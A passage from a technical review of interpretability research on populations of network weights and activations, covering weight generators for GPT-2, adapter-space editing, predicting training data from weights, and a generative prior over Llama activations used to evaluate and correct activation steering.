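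The generator's advantage over retrieval shrinks at the largest size. It had the lower error on 61 of the 85 mixtures at each of the two smaller sizes, but on only 43 at the largest. Its average error was still lower there because it beat retrieval by larger margins than it lost by. Most of the gain came on mixtures relatively far from their nearest neighbour in the training data, where retrieval is least useful.

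Performance was very different on mixtures of several kinds of text and on those with only one:

| Requested mixture | Source | 51 million parameters | 124 million | 355 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several kinds of text (80 mixtures) | Generator | 2.66% | 2.57% | 3.39% |
| | Nearest real model | 4.43% | 4.26% | 4.37% |
| One kind of text (5 mixtures) | Generator | 26.27% | 29.79% | 32.65% |
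| | Nearest real model | 26.83% | 30.38% | 32.23% |

A model trained on a mixture of several kinds of data usually has neighbours on different sides, so the generator can interpolate between them. Models trained only on code or only on French lie at the edge of the range. When the researchers withhold all four models of one of these kinds, every remaining model has trained on at least some other data, so the generator has to extrapolate, and it does no better than retrieval.

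The generated models also respond too weakly to the requested mixture. Biggs and colleagues measured how quickly the logarithm of perplexity on one kind of text falls as that text's share of the mixture rises. On average, the slope for generated models was 54% of that for real ones at the smallest size, 46% at the middle size and 42% at the largest. For French at the smallest size, the slopes imply that going from none to all French lowers perplexity by about 65% in real models and about 51% in generated ones. The response was weakest for books, at 23% of the real slope at the smallest size and 12% at the largest.

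Part of this shortfall probably comes from the single-text mixtures, which strongly affect the slopes and which the generator handles badly. The generator's samples also vary less than real models do for a given mixture, and a classifier could tell generated codes from real ones in 40 of 41 test cases. The generator has learned roughly where a model with a given mixture should lie, but not the full distribution of models that training on that mixture could produce.

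## What a population of weights shows about how networks were trained

The GPT-2 generator could predict the effect of an unseen training mixture only because mixtures change the weights in a regular way. Researchers can measure that regularity without a generator by comparing the collected networks directly, using similarity scores, regression and PCA. These simpler methods have produced most of the findings about populations of weights.

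### Which way training moved the GPT-2 weights

For each size in the GPT-2 zoo, Biggs and colleagues subtracted the shared trunk's weights from those of each finished network. The result, d_i for network i, records how far the last part of training moved every weight, and in which direction. They compared these vectors by cosine similarity:

cos(d_i, d_j) = (d_i · d_j) / (‖d_i‖ ‖d_j‖)

This is 1 if two networks moved in the same direction and 0 if they moved at right angles.

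All the branches share some movement, whatever text they train on. This makes every pair look similar, so the researchers also calculated the similarities after subtracting the average movement. For example, if the average is (4, 0) and two networks moved by (4, 1) and (5, 0), their cosine similarity is 0.97. Subtracting the average leaves (0, 1) and (1, 0), which have a similarity of 0.

The table gives the average similarity before and after this correction.

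| Pair of networks | 51 million parameters | 124 million | 355 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same single kind of text | 0.92 → 0.89 | 0.90 → 0.87 | 0.85 → 0.80 |
| Different single kinds of text | 0.26 → −0.07 | 0.27 → −0.05 | 0.24 → −0.02 |
| Two different mixtures of several kinds | 0.60 → 0.17 | 0.62 → 0.12 | 0.61 → 0.08 |

Networks that finish training on the same kind of text move in much the same direction, even with different seeds, while those that finish on different kinds move almost at right angles once the average drift is subtracted. The small negative similarities mean little, because subtracting the average makes the vectors sum to zero, which forces some to point away from each other.

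Differences in behaviour follow a similar pattern, but only for the single-text networks. Biggs and colleagues compared the networks' top choice for the next token at 327,680 positions. Two networks trained on the same kind of text, differing only in their seed, disagreed at 17% to 19% of positions, and two trained on different kinds disagreed at 37% to 41%. But two networks trained on different mixtures of several kinds disagreed at only 18% to 20%. This suggests that moderate changes to a mixture have little effect on a network's top choices, although the comparison is imperfect because single-text networks may disagree unusually often on text unlike their own.

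### How much the mixture explains

Biggs and colleagues split the variation in the weights of the 20 single-text networks into variation between the five kinds of text and variation within each kind. Variation between kinds accounts for 94% of the total at the smallest size, 92% at the middle size and 87% at the largest.

These figures are slightly too high, because the averages of five small groups differ by chance. Even if the text had no effect, the share would be about 4/19, or 21%. Correcting for this bias gives 92%, 90% and 82%.

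The other 80 networks each have a mixture of their own. With only one network per mixture, nobody can separate the effect of the mixture from the effect of the seed in the same way. The researchers instead withheld each mixture in turn, fitted a formula to the remaining networks, and used it to predict the withheld network's movement from its five proportions. They scored the predictions by

R² = 1 − (squared error of the formula) / (squared error of predicting the average)

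An R² of 1 is a perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than predicting the average movement of the other networks. The best formula used squares and products of the proportions. A linear formula scored between −0.09 and 0.05, so the weights do not depend on the proportions in a simple, additive way.

The table compares the two analyses for different parts of the network. Each cell gives the results for the three sizes, from smallest to largest.

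| Part of the network | Variance explained among single-text networks, corrected | Variance predicted for mixed-text networks |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 92% / 90% / 82% | 33% / 34% / 22% |
| Token embeddings | 93% / 93% / 92% | 35% / 46% / 40% |
| Transformer layers | 88% / 84% / 76% | 24% / 19% / 15% |

Much of the gap between the columns comes from the choice of networks. Training only on code and training only on French are about as different as two mixtures in this zoo can be, so the text has a much larger effect than the seed. Suppose two groups have averages of 10 and −10, with a variance of 1 within each group. The variance between the groups is 100, which is 99% of the total. If the averages are 1 and −1 instead, and the variance within each group is still 1, the share falls to 50%.

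The second analysis is also a harder test because it has to predict networks that weren't used to fit it, while the first uses each group's own average. Much of what it has to predict may be noise. The first five principal components of the compressed codes account for 84% of the variance, and a quadratic formula fitted to the mixtures explains 95% of the variation in those five components. Most of the later components reflect differences specific to individual networks, and Biggs and colleagues attribute the low scores to these differences.

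The lower figures are more relevant to ordinary language models, because developers normally train on a mixture of text, though a better formula might predict more. The higher figures are closer to an upper limit on the mixture's influence. Both sets of figures would probably be lower without the shared trunk.

The mixture has a clearer effect on the token embeddings, probably in part because French text and Python code use different tokens and so train different embeddings. The embeddings account for 51% of the weights and 87% of the variance between networks at the smallest model size, but only 15% of the weights and 35% of the variance at the largest. This helps explain why the whole-network figures fall as the models grow.

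The variation is also concentrated in a few directions. Biggs and colleagues measured this with the effective rank,

(sum of λ)² / (sum of λ²)

where each λ is the variance along one principal component. If the variance is spread evenly over k directions, the effective rank is k. The maximum for 100 networks is 99, but the zoo's effective ranks are 4.5, 5.6 and 8.7. Five proportions that must add up to 100% leave four free numbers, so the smallest networks vary in hardly more directions than the mixtures do. Larger networks have more variation that the mixture doesn't account for.

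### What the generator adds

The generator can produce complete networks for new mixtures, and it can also infer the mixture from a network's weights. Biggs and colleagues ran the flow backwards, from a network's code to noise. The probability of that noise, corrected for how much the flow stretches or squeezes the space, gives the probability of the code under a particular mixture. They repeated the calculation for all 85 mixtures and picked the one that gave the code the highest probability. This identified the correct mixture for 94% to 97% of held-out networks, compared with about 1% for random guessing.

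Biggs and colleagues don't compare this result with a simple classifier. The mixture largely determines the first five components of the code, so a method that matched only those components might do nearly as well.

### 65,000 adapters, each for one face

The largest study of structure in adapter weights is *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models* (2024). Dravid and colleagues fine-tuned a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion about 65,000 times, each time on ten synthetic pictures of one person. Each run produced a rank-1 LoRA adapter with 99,648 numbers, which lets the generator draw that person in new scenes.

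The researchers applied PCA to the adapters and called the resulting space weights2weights. The original photographs behind the synthetic pictures came with labels, such as whether the person had a beard. For each label, the researchers trained a linear classifier on the first 1,000 components to separate the adapters with the attribute from those without it. The direction n at right angles to the dividing boundary then serves as an edit:

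edited weights = original weights + α · n

where α sets the strength. The result is a new adapter, so the change appears in every picture it helps to draw.

Dravid and colleagues compared these edits with asking for the attribute in the prompt and with Concept Sliders, which trains a separate adapter for each attribute from contrasting prompts. They used a face-recognition network to measure whether the person was still recognisable, and other networks to measure how much the picture changed overall and how well it matched a description of the edit. Each cell gives the scores for prompting, Concept Sliders and weights2weights, in that order.

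| Edit | Person still recognisable (higher is better) | Overall change to the picture (lower is better) | Match to the description (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.39 / 0.33 / 0.45 | 0.30 / 0.39 / 0.31 | 1.98 / 3.50 / 4.13 |
| Chubby face | 0.29 / 0.33 / 0.45 | 0.41 / 0.38 / 0.36 | 1.12 / 2.21 / 2.16 |
| Narrow eyes | 0.52 / 0.53 / 0.72 | 0.32 / 0.30 / 0.19 | 0.17 / 0.01 / 0.59 |

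The weights2weights edits kept the person most recognisable in all three cases and were the best or close to the best on the other measures. In a user study, 25 participants preferred them to Concept Sliders 72% of the time and to prompting 87% of the time.

The same space can be used to build an adapter from a single photograph, a process called inversion. Ordinary fine-tuning on one picture tends to overfit to it. Inversion adjusts only the adapter's position along the first 10,000 components, so the result must combine patterns found in the existing adapters. On 100 new faces, inversion scored 0.64 for recognisability, compared with 0.43 for ordinary fine-tuning on one picture and 0.69 for fine-tuning on several. It took 55 seconds, compared with 200 or more for fine-tuning.

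Dravid and colleagues sampled new people without training a generator, by drawing the position along each component from its own bell curve and treating the components as independent. The samples produced realistic and consistent faces that differed from those of the nearest training adapters, although they shared features such as the jawline. The researchers judged these differences by looking at examples, which is weaker evidence of novelty than the distance tests that Zeng and colleagues applied to other generators.

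The space is low-dimensional only relative to the full set of adapter weights. Inversion worked best with 10,000 components, which is still a tenth of the number of weights in the adapter. With 1,000 components it failed to capture a consistent identity, and with 20,000 it overfitted to the photograph. The components don't correspond to single attributes. The first appears to change age, hair colour and hairstyle together, which is why the researchers needed labels to find directions that better isolate one attribute.

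Even the labelled directions can mix attributes that tend to occur together, such as being male and having a beard. This overlap shrank as the researchers added more adapters. Faces with rare features remained difficult to invert, because inversion can only find the closest match within the space. They also found similar editing directions in two much smaller collections, one of 120 adapters for dog breeds and one of 197 for types of car.

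### Predicting accuracy and training progress

Simple statistics of a network's weights can be enough to predict its accuracy. In *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020) collected 120,000 small CNNs trained on four datasets. Using only these statistics, they predicted accuracy with an R² above 0.98, without running the networks on any images. Their predictor could also rank networks trained on a dataset that was absent from its training data.

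A high R² is easier to reach when a collection contains both failed and successful networks, because telling them apart accounts for much of the score. Distinguishing between well-trained networks is harder and usually more useful.

Schürholt, Kostadinov and Borth (2021), in *Hyper-Representations*, replaced hand-picked statistics with codes that a network learns from the weights without labels. The encoder uses attention, so a code can reflect relationships between weights as well as their individual sizes. These codes carry information about accuracy, training progress and hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). *Nowcasting Future Performance* predicts the final accuracy of a network that is still training, which earlier work on predicting properties mostly did not do.

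All these methods learned from purpose-built zoos. In *Learning Model Representations Using Publicly Available Model Hubs*, Falk, Schürholt and colleagues (2025) instead trained an encoder on 2,000 vision models from Hugging Face, with 171 billion weights in total. About half of the models had apparently been trained on versions of ImageNet, and the rest came with no information about their training data.

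They tested the codes on ResNet-18 zoos made in the laboratory. They saved checkpoints at seven points between epochs 1 and 25, then fitted a linear formula to predict each property from the codes. The table compares the encoder trained on public models with one trained on a zoo of CIFAR-100 classifiers. The generalisation gap is the difference between a network's accuracy on its training data and on new data.

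| Property | Dataset of the tested networks | R², encoder trained on a zoo | R², encoder trained on public models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | CIFAR-10 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| | CIFAR-100 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| | Tiny-ImageNet | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Generalisation gap | CIFAR-10 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| | CIFAR-100 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| | Tiny-ImageNet | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Epoch | CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| | CIFAR-100 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
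| | Tiny-ImageNet | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The zoo-trained encoder did better throughout, even on networks for datasets absent from its own training. The public models still produced useful codes, except for predicting the accuracy and generalisation gap of CIFAR-10 networks. But accuracy generally rises during training, so a code that records the epoch already contains much of the information needed to predict accuracy. The formulas also required networks with known properties, and all the tests used laboratory networks. The results therefore don't show how well the method would work on undocumented models, where it would be most useful.

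For those models, a method that reads weights should have to beat the family-tree average that Horwitz and colleagues used, which is computed without reading the models' weights.

### Finding out what a public model trained on

Hugging Face hosted more than 2.6 million public model repositories on 28 February 2026, according to *Learning From the Best* (2026), and finding the right one is hard. Horwitz and colleagues searched the site for "peacock" and got fewer than 100 results, although tens of thousands of models had been trained on ImageNet, which has a peacock class.

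Model Jungle, a collection of fine-tuned image models, tests whether the weights can supply this missing information. A predictor must identify which classes of image were in each model's fine-tuning data. Heo, Seo and Yoo (2026), in *What Linear Probes Miss*, make this prediction from a single layer. They multiply the layer's weight matrix W by a set of learned test vectors U and feed the result, WU, to an encoder. Different layers can give the same WU, so their method, MVProbe, also uses products such as WᵀW, which record how similar the columns of W are to one another.

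Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Reference Matters*, improved on this by first subtracting the weights of the pretrained model. All the models in a family start from the same layer, W_pre, and fine-tuning adds a change, Δ. The product is then

WU = W_pre U + ΔU

The first term is the same for every model in the family, so it can't distinguish them. Subtracting it leaves only the effect of fine-tuning, just as subtracting the trunk does for the GPT-2 zoo. A refined version of the method learns what to subtract, starting from the average weights of the fine-tuned models. Like the correction for drift, this removes changes that all the models share.

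The table shows the percentage of classes that each method correctly marked as present or absent. The last three columns give results for vision transformers with different kinds of pretraining.

| Method | ResNet | Supervised | Masked autoencoder | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple weight statistics | 65.8% | 52.4% | 50.5% | 50.5% |
| MVProbe | 91.1% | 92.4% | 81.2% | 77.9% |
| Pretrained weights subtracted | 96.8% | 95.9% | 83.8% | 77.9% |
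| Learned reference subtracted | 97.3% | 96.5% | 85.2% | 79.1% |

Guessing at random for each class would score 50%, so the simple statistics that predicted accuracy so well are nearly useless here for the vision transformers. Statistics such as the average and spread of a layer's weights do not change when the weights are rearranged. They can show that training went well, but information about particular classes probably depends on which weights changed.

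These methods are most useful within a family of models that share a pretrained ancestor. If the family is unknown, Shin and colleagues suggest grouping models by the distance between their weights and using each group's average as the starting reference.

### No circuit found so far

These studies connect weights to training conditions, overall performance and, for the face adapters, visible attributes. None identifies a mechanism or circuit, meaning a set of units and connections that carries out a step of the network's computation.

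The GPT-2 analysis can't show what any connection does. Its cosine similarities, variance shares and effective ranks depend only on the inner products between the networks' movements in weight space. Rotating the whole space would leave those inner products unchanged but scramble the connections so thoroughly that the networks would stop working. The analysis would therefore produce the same results for working and scrambled networks. Separating the embeddings from the transformer layers does locate some of the variation, but only within very large parts of the network.

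Model Jungle narrows the location to one layer, but like a probe, the predictor doesn't show whether or how the network uses the information. Dravid and colleagues come closer, because they change the weights and observe the effect. Moving an adapter along the beard direction gives the person in the picture a beard, so the direction has a causal effect. But the direction may involve any or all of the adapter's 99,648 numbers, and the experiment doesn't trace how they lead the image generator to draw a beard.

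## Training and checking a generator of language-model activations

Luo and colleagues chose to model activations because each example doesn't require a separate training run, as a set of weights does, and because this avoids the problem of reordered units. All the vectors come from one fixed network, so the 500th number in every vector comes from the same place in that network. The order of the numbers is arbitrary, but it stays the same throughout the dataset.

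Luo and colleagues also wanted to avoid the assumption, built into existing tools such as PCA and SAEs, that a few linear directions can describe an activation. Flow matching doesn't require this assumption and works with any architecture. Other researchers had already trained diffusion models on the activations of DINO, a vision model, but mainly as a step towards generating images.

### From web text to training vectors

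Luo and colleagues trained versions of the Generative Latent Prior (GLP) on two language models, Llama1B and Llama8B. They prepared the data as follows:

1. Feed the language model documents from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, with at most 2,048 tokens per document.
2. Record the residual stream at the middle layer, which is layer 7 of 16 in Llama1B and layer 15 of 32 in Llama8B.
3. Keep the vector for every token except the marker that opens each document.
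4. Pass the vectors through the rolling buffer described earlier, until the generator has seen a billion of them.
5. Standardise the vectors by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation.

Standardisation matters because flow matching mixes each activation with noise that has a standard deviation of 1. A Llama8B activation has 4,096 numbers and an average length of 11.6, so a typical number is about 11.6 / √4,096 ≈ 0.18. Without rescaling, a mixture with t = 0.2 would contain more noise than activation. After rescaling, t = 0.5 is an even mixture. The sampling program reverses the rescaling at the end so that the language model receives vectors of the usual size.

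Training then follows the flow-matching recipe from the first section.

### A stack of wide feed-forward blocks

GLP models each activation by itself, so it needs no attention layers. It is a stack of feed-forward blocks based on Llama 3's design. For Llama1B, whose activations have 2,048 numbers, the generator uses a running vector of 4,096 numbers. Each block computes 8,192 hidden values from this vector and multiplies each one by a gate, another number computed from the same vector. It then maps the results back to 4,096 numbers and adds them to the running vector. The value of t adjusts the gates, so the same block can behave differently at different noise levels.

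In early experiments, Luo and colleagues found that the generator produced good samples only if it was wide enough relative to the activations. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) gives a mathematical reason, in work on image features. The real data may occupy only a small part of their space, but the added noise spreads in every direction, and the generator has to predict the noise too. If it squeezes n numbers through a layer of only d, it loses track of the noise in n − d directions. Noise contributes a variance of 1 in each direction, so the mean squared error per number is at least

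(n − d) / n

A generator with a width of 1,024 could therefore never reach a loss below 0.5 on Llama1B's activations, however many blocks it had. The same paper tested this by training generators to reproduce a single image, encoded as vectors of 768 numbers. A generator with a width of 384 had a loss of 0.52, while one with a width of 768 reached 0.024. Doubling the depth of the narrow generator made little difference.

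Luo and colleagues trained four generators for Llama1B, with 3, 6, 12 and 24 blocks and 0.5 billion to 3.3 billion parameters. For Llama8B, they trained one with 6 blocks and 3.4 billion parameters. The largest Llama1B generator is nearly three times the size of the model whose activations it generates. Each run used a single A100 graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the longest took 5.6 days.

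Each generator trained on every activation only once. A billion Llama1B activations contain about 2 trillion numbers, or roughly 620 for each parameter of the largest generator. GLP therefore can't have stored more than a small part of its data, although Luo and colleagues don't report a nearest-neighbour test. HyperDiffusion, which copied heavily, has more parameters than there are numbers in its training data.

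### How the loss falls with compute

Luo and colleagues followed the loss of the four Llama1B generators during training and fitted a curve to the lowest loss reached with each amount of compute:

L(C) = 0.52 + 435.1 × C^(−0.169)

Here C is the number of operations, estimated with the earlier rule of thumb for training. The 0.52 is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, and the other term is the gap above the floor. For the largest generator,

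C = 6 × 3.3 billion × 1 billion ≈ 2 × 10¹⁹

L = 0.52 + 435.1 × (2 × 10¹⁹)^(−0.169) ≈ 0.52 + 0.24 = 0.76

Halving the remaining gap would take about 60 times the compute, since 60^(−0.169) ≈ 0.50. This would bring the loss to 0.64 and require about 1.2 × 10²¹ operations, which would take most of a year on one A100 at the speed of the longest run.

A generator that always predicted zero would have a loss of 2, because the noise and the standardised activation each contribute a variance of 1. The best linear predictor that treats each number in the vector separately, using only its mean and variance, has an error of 1 / ((1 − t)² + t²), which averages π/2, or about 1.57, over all values of t. GLP's loss of 0.76 is less than half of that, so GLP has almost certainly learned a good deal about how the numbers in an activation vary together.

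The loss floor is above zero because even a perfect generator can't determine exactly which activation a mixture came from. *Diagnosing and Improving Diffusion Models by Estimating the Optimal Loss Value* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) shows that the lowest possible loss depends on the data and the noise settings, not on the architecture. It also shows that the losses of image generators with 120 million to 1.5 billion parameters follow a power law more closely once the floor is subtracted, which supports the form of the GLP curve.

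But Luo and colleagues estimated the loss floor of 0.52 by extending a fitted curve well below any loss they reached. A somewhat different floor and exponent might fit almost as well, and would change the estimate of 60 times the compute. Xu and colleagues' method for estimating the floor directly from the data would be a useful check.

The loss also measures only how well the generator removes noise. Luo and colleagues found that lower losses correlated with better steering and concept detection, but they needed other tests to check whether complete samples resemble real activations.

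### Comparing means and covariances

People can look at a generated image and see whether it is any good, but they can't do this with a list of 2,048 numbers. Luo and colleagues therefore measured the Fréchet distance between generated and real activations. Wu (2026), in *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances*, traces the idea to a 1957 paper by the mathematician Maurice Fréchet on the distance between probability distributions. The version now common for generators summarises each set of vectors by its mean μ and its covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) gives the formula, where r stands for real and g for generated:

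FD = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r^½ Σ_g Σ_r^½)^½)

Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. When each vector contains a single number, the formula reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If the real values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the generated ones have 0.1 and 0.8, the distance is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

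Luo and colleagues measured the distance between 50,000 activations generated by GLP and 50,000 real ones, taking one token from each document. GLP started from pure noise and took 1,000 steps. For comparison, they also measured SAE reconstructions of real activations, though the SAE has an easier task because it starts from the real activations. Finally, they measured the distance between two sets of real activations. This is the lowest distance we can expect from a generator, because two finite samples always differ a little by chance.

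| Source of activations | Parameters | Fréchet distance, Llama1B | Fréchet distance, Llama8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other real activations | – | 0.22 | 2.60 |
| GLP, 3 blocks | 0.5 billion | 0.68 | – |
| GLP, 6 blocks | 0.9 billion (Llama1B), 3.4 billion (Llama8B) | 0.61 | 5.93 |
| GLP, 12 blocks | 1.7 billion | 0.55 | – |
| GLP, 24 blocks | 3.3 billion | 0.53 | – |
| SAE reconstructions | 0.1 billion (Llama1B), 1.0 billion (Llama8B) | 1.99 | 6.91 |

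On Llama1B, the best GLP scores 0.31 above the lowest expected score, while the SAE scores 1.77 above it. The GLP's lead is much smaller on Llama8B, where the corresponding figures are 3.33 and 4.31. The two comparisons differ in more than the language model, because the Llama8B generator has only six blocks and the SAE it is compared with has eight times as many features as the one for Llama1B. On both models, even the best GLP scores more than twice the real-versus-real distance.

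The Fréchet distance compares only means and covariances. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with the corners of two different pentagons. The two sets of points have the same mean and covariance, so the distance between them is 0.00.

This leaves out an important comparison for GLP, with samples from a multivariate normal distribution that has the same mean and covariance as the real activations. Those samples should score close to 0.22, better than any of the generators, while missing every other feature of the real distribution. GLP's advantage over the SAE therefore doesn't show that GLP has learned the complicated structure that motivated the project. SAE reconstructions may do badly simply because they leave out part of each activation, which would lower the variance.

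A low distance is also weak evidence that a generator covers the whole range of real data. Vashist and colleagues compared random subsets of ImageNet with statistics from the full set of 1.2 million training images. The distances were 4.13, 1.37 and 0.85 for subsets of 10,000, 30,000 and 50,000 images. All the images were real, so the distances differed only because of sample size. To control for sample size, Luo and colleagues use 50,000 activations throughout and report the distance between sets of real activations. But a program that stored 50,000 real activations and returned only those would also match that distance.

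Vashist and colleagues suggest measuring two nearest-neighbour distances instead. The distance from each generated sample to the nearest real one measures realism, and the distance from each real sample to the nearest generated one measures coverage, or whether any region is missing. In the ImageNet test, the coverage distance fell from 10.57 to 9.56 as the subset grew, while the realism distance stayed at about 10.6. The same measurements would show whether GLP's remaining error comes from unrealistic activations or from missing ones, which a single Fréchet distance can't distinguish.

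### Two components out of 4,096

Luo and colleagues also plotted generated and real activations from Llama8B along the first two principal components of the real ones. With too few sampling steps, the generated points covered only part of the real range. From about 20 steps, the generated and real points were hard to tell apart.

The initial narrow range is expected with flow matching, because a single step from pure noise would send every sample to the average activation.

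The plot shows that GLP has not missed any large group of activations that stands out along these two directions, but it can't show errors in the other 4,094 directions. Luo and colleagues made the same plot for the SAE's reconstructions, which also looked almost identical to real activations despite doing worse on the other tests. So the plot can expose a bad generator, but it can't distinguish a good one from a mediocre one.

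### Putting rebuilt activations back into the model

For the third check, Luo and colleagues replaced the activations in Llama8B with rebuilt versions, let the model finish its computation, and measured how much worse it predicted the text. They used 2,048 sequences of up to 128 tokens, from a collection that neither GLP nor the SAE had trained on, and replaced the activation of every token except special markers.

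GLP received a real activation mixed evenly with noise (t = 0.5) and removed the noise in 20 steps. A sample generated from pure noise would have been unrelated to the text. The table gives the rise in the language model's loss and the corresponding rise in perplexity, assuming the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Rise in loss, GLP | Rise in loss, SAE | Rise in perplexity, GLP | Rise in perplexity, SAE |
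|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama8B, base version | 0.0513 | 0.1976 | 5% | 22% |
| Llama8B, tuned to follow instructions | 0.0860 | 0.2224 | 9% | 25% |

Both tools were trained on the base version, so the second row shows that they still work on a fine-tuned version, though less well. Luo and colleagues suggest that the SAE does worse because it gives up accuracy to use only a few directions, which takes its reconstructions off-manifold. GLP may change an activation slightly but keep it on-manifold.

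This is the most informative of the three checks because it weights errors by how much they disturb the language model. It also tests far more of the activation's structure than a plot of two components. But it measures how well GLP repairs a damaged activation, and the starting vector still contains much of the original. The result depends heavily on the amount of noise. At t = 0, GLP would return the activation unchanged and score a perfect 0, and near t = 1 it would have almost none of the original to work from.

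The comparison with the SAE is hard to interpret. Luo and colleagues liken the noise to the SAE's limit on active features, since both remove information that the generator or SAE must restore. But they don't match the amount removed, and an SAE allowed more active features would normally rebuild activations more accurately. Results for several noise levels and several SAEs would make the comparison fairer. Adding a simple linear formula for removing noise would show how much of the score requires a generator with billions of parameters.

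### One token and one layer at a time

GLP generates the activation for a single token. It can't produce the 20 related activations of a 20-token sentence, because it isn't trained on which activations occur together. Luo and colleagues suggest that modelling several tokens at once could capture these relationships and allow new uses.

Users also can't specify what kind of activation the generator should produce, such as one about baseball. When it repairs an activation, its only input is the noisy version. Luo and colleagues propose adding the clean activation as an input to preserve more information. The later generator by Shi and colleagues, mentioned in the first section, takes a written description.

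Most of the GLP results concern one layer of each language model. Luo and colleagues also trained a version on all 16 layers of Llama1B, giving it the layer's position along with t. On the middle layer, its Fréchet distance was 0.66, compared with 0.55 for a generator trained only on that layer. Subtracting the real-versus-real distance of 0.22 leaves 0.44 and 0.33, so the shared generator's excess is a third larger. That seems a modest loss of quality for a model that handles 16 layers, although this comparison covers only one of them.

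### The same method on protein models

An independent team, Hinjos and Urcelay (2026), repeated the procedure on ESM-2, a family of models that read proteins as sequences of amino acids, much as a language model reads words. In *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, they trained generators on a version with 8 million parameters, whose activations have 320 numbers, and on one with 650 million parameters, whose activations have 1,280 numbers.

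Hinjos and Urcelay ran random proteins from a sample of 5 million through the models and recorded one vector per amino acid, at layer 4 of the small model and layer 18 of the large one. Other researchers had already published SAEs for these layers. Hinjos and Urcelay stored the activations on disk instead of using a buffer, so that generators of different depths could train on the same data. They removed the proteins they planned to use in later tests, since about 98% of those also appear in the database that supplied the training proteins.

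The architecture follows GLP, with 3, 6, 12 or 24 blocks and a width twice that of the activation. For the small protein model, Hinjos and Urcelay trained one generator of each depth on 100 million activations and another on 500 million. For the large model, they used only 100 million, which made 12 generators in all. The table shows the shallowest and deepest generators for each model and training-set size. The Fréchet distances are multiples of the distance between two sets of real activations, because raw distances aren't comparable between models whose activations differ in length.

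| Protein model | Training activations | Blocks | Generator parameters | Relative Fréchet distance | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million parameters | 100 million | 3 | 11.1 million | 4.47 | 1.017 |
| | 100 million | 24 | 80.0 million | 4.06 | 0.924 |
| | 500 million | 3 | 11.1 million | 3.33 | 0.946 |
| | 500 million | 24 | 80.0 million | 2.42 | 0.835 |
| 650 million parameters | 100 million | 3 | 177 million | 4.24 | 1.038 |
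| | 100 million | 24 | 1.28 billion | 3.86 | 0.877 |

Deeper generators did better on both protein models, although 6 blocks were hardly better than 3 on the Fréchet distance. The best Fréchet distance was 2.42 times the distance between two sets of real activations, close to GLP's ratio of 0.53 / 0.22 ≈ 2.4 on Llama1B. With enough steps, the samples also matched real activations on the first two principal components.

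More data improved the samples more than extra depth did. With 500 million activations, even the 3-block generator had a lower Fréchet distance than the 24-block generator trained on 100 million, and it used about 30% less compute. But its loss was slightly higher (0.946 versus 0.924). The loss is therefore an imperfect measure of the quality of complete samples, at least when generators train on different amounts of data.

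Hinjos and Urcelay found that the losses of the eight generators for the small model fall on a single curve when plotted against compute. The exponent is about 0.056, compared with 0.169 for GLP, which suggests that loss falls much more slowly. Most of that difference may come from how the two teams fitted their curves. The protein runs cover too narrow a range of compute to estimate a floor on the loss, and if the floor is assumed to be zero, the smallest and largest runs alone give almost the same exponent as the full fit. Over the same range of compute, GLP's formula predicts a fall in total loss from about 1.44 to 1.02. Assuming a zero floor there too gives an exponent of about 0.096, much closer to the protein result.

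Xu and colleagues' result implies that each set of activations has its own lowest achievable loss, so a loss of 0.835 on one network can't be compared directly with 0.76 on another. The protein generators therefore aren't necessarily better than GLP, although their losses are also lower at the same compute.

The replication shows that the training method also works on another kind of data and on networks both smaller and larger than a hundred million parameters. Its evidence about sample quality has the same gaps as the original's, since it relies on the Fréchet distance and a plot of two components. The replication also covers only one layer of each protein model.

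## Correcting edited activations with a generator

A longer steering vector usually brings out the intended concept more strongly, but it also damages the generated text. When Luo and colleagues steered Llama8B towards positive sentiment and had it continue a sentence about government plans, the model generated "to build a new 1,000,000,000" and kept adding zeros.

The usual explanation is that the steering vector pushes activations off-manifold, outside the region that real activations occupy, where the later layers work unreliably. The best support comes from cases simple enough for researchers to map that region. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) uses questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" Steering along a curve fitted to real activations moved the model's answers smoothly from one day to the next, while steering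 in a straight line produced outputs far from the normal pattern. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar result for a model predicting numbers from distributions with different means.

Nobody can map this region for ordinary text, so the explanation is still a hypothesis there. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes it, and *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) describes it only as a possible cause. A generator trained on real activations offers a way to act on the hypothesis without mapping the region.

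### Adding noise and removing it again

Luo and colleagues adapted their correction from SDEdit, an image-editing method that makes a crude picture realistic by adding noise and then removing it. For each steered activation, the correction works as follows:

1. Add the steering vector, multiplied by the chosen strength, to the activation.
2. Standardise the result using the mean and standard deviation of real activations.
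3. Mix it evenly with random noise, which corresponds to t = 0.5.
4. Have GLP remove the noise in 20 steps, from t = 0.5 down to t = 0.
5. Restore the original scale and put the vector back into the language model.

The starting point still contains half of the edited activation, so the result resembles that activation. The noise hides the finer details, and GLP replaces them with details that usually occur alongside the parts that remain.

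A simplified case shows what survives. Suppose real activations follow a bell curve centred on zero in every direction, with no connection between directions. If their standard deviation in one direction is s, a perfect generator keeps, on average, this fraction of an edit in that direction:

(1 − t) · s / √((1 − t)² · s² + t²)

| Standard deviation of real activations in the direction of the edit | Kept at t = 0.2 | Kept at t = 0.5 | Kept at t = 0.7 |
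|---|---|---|---|
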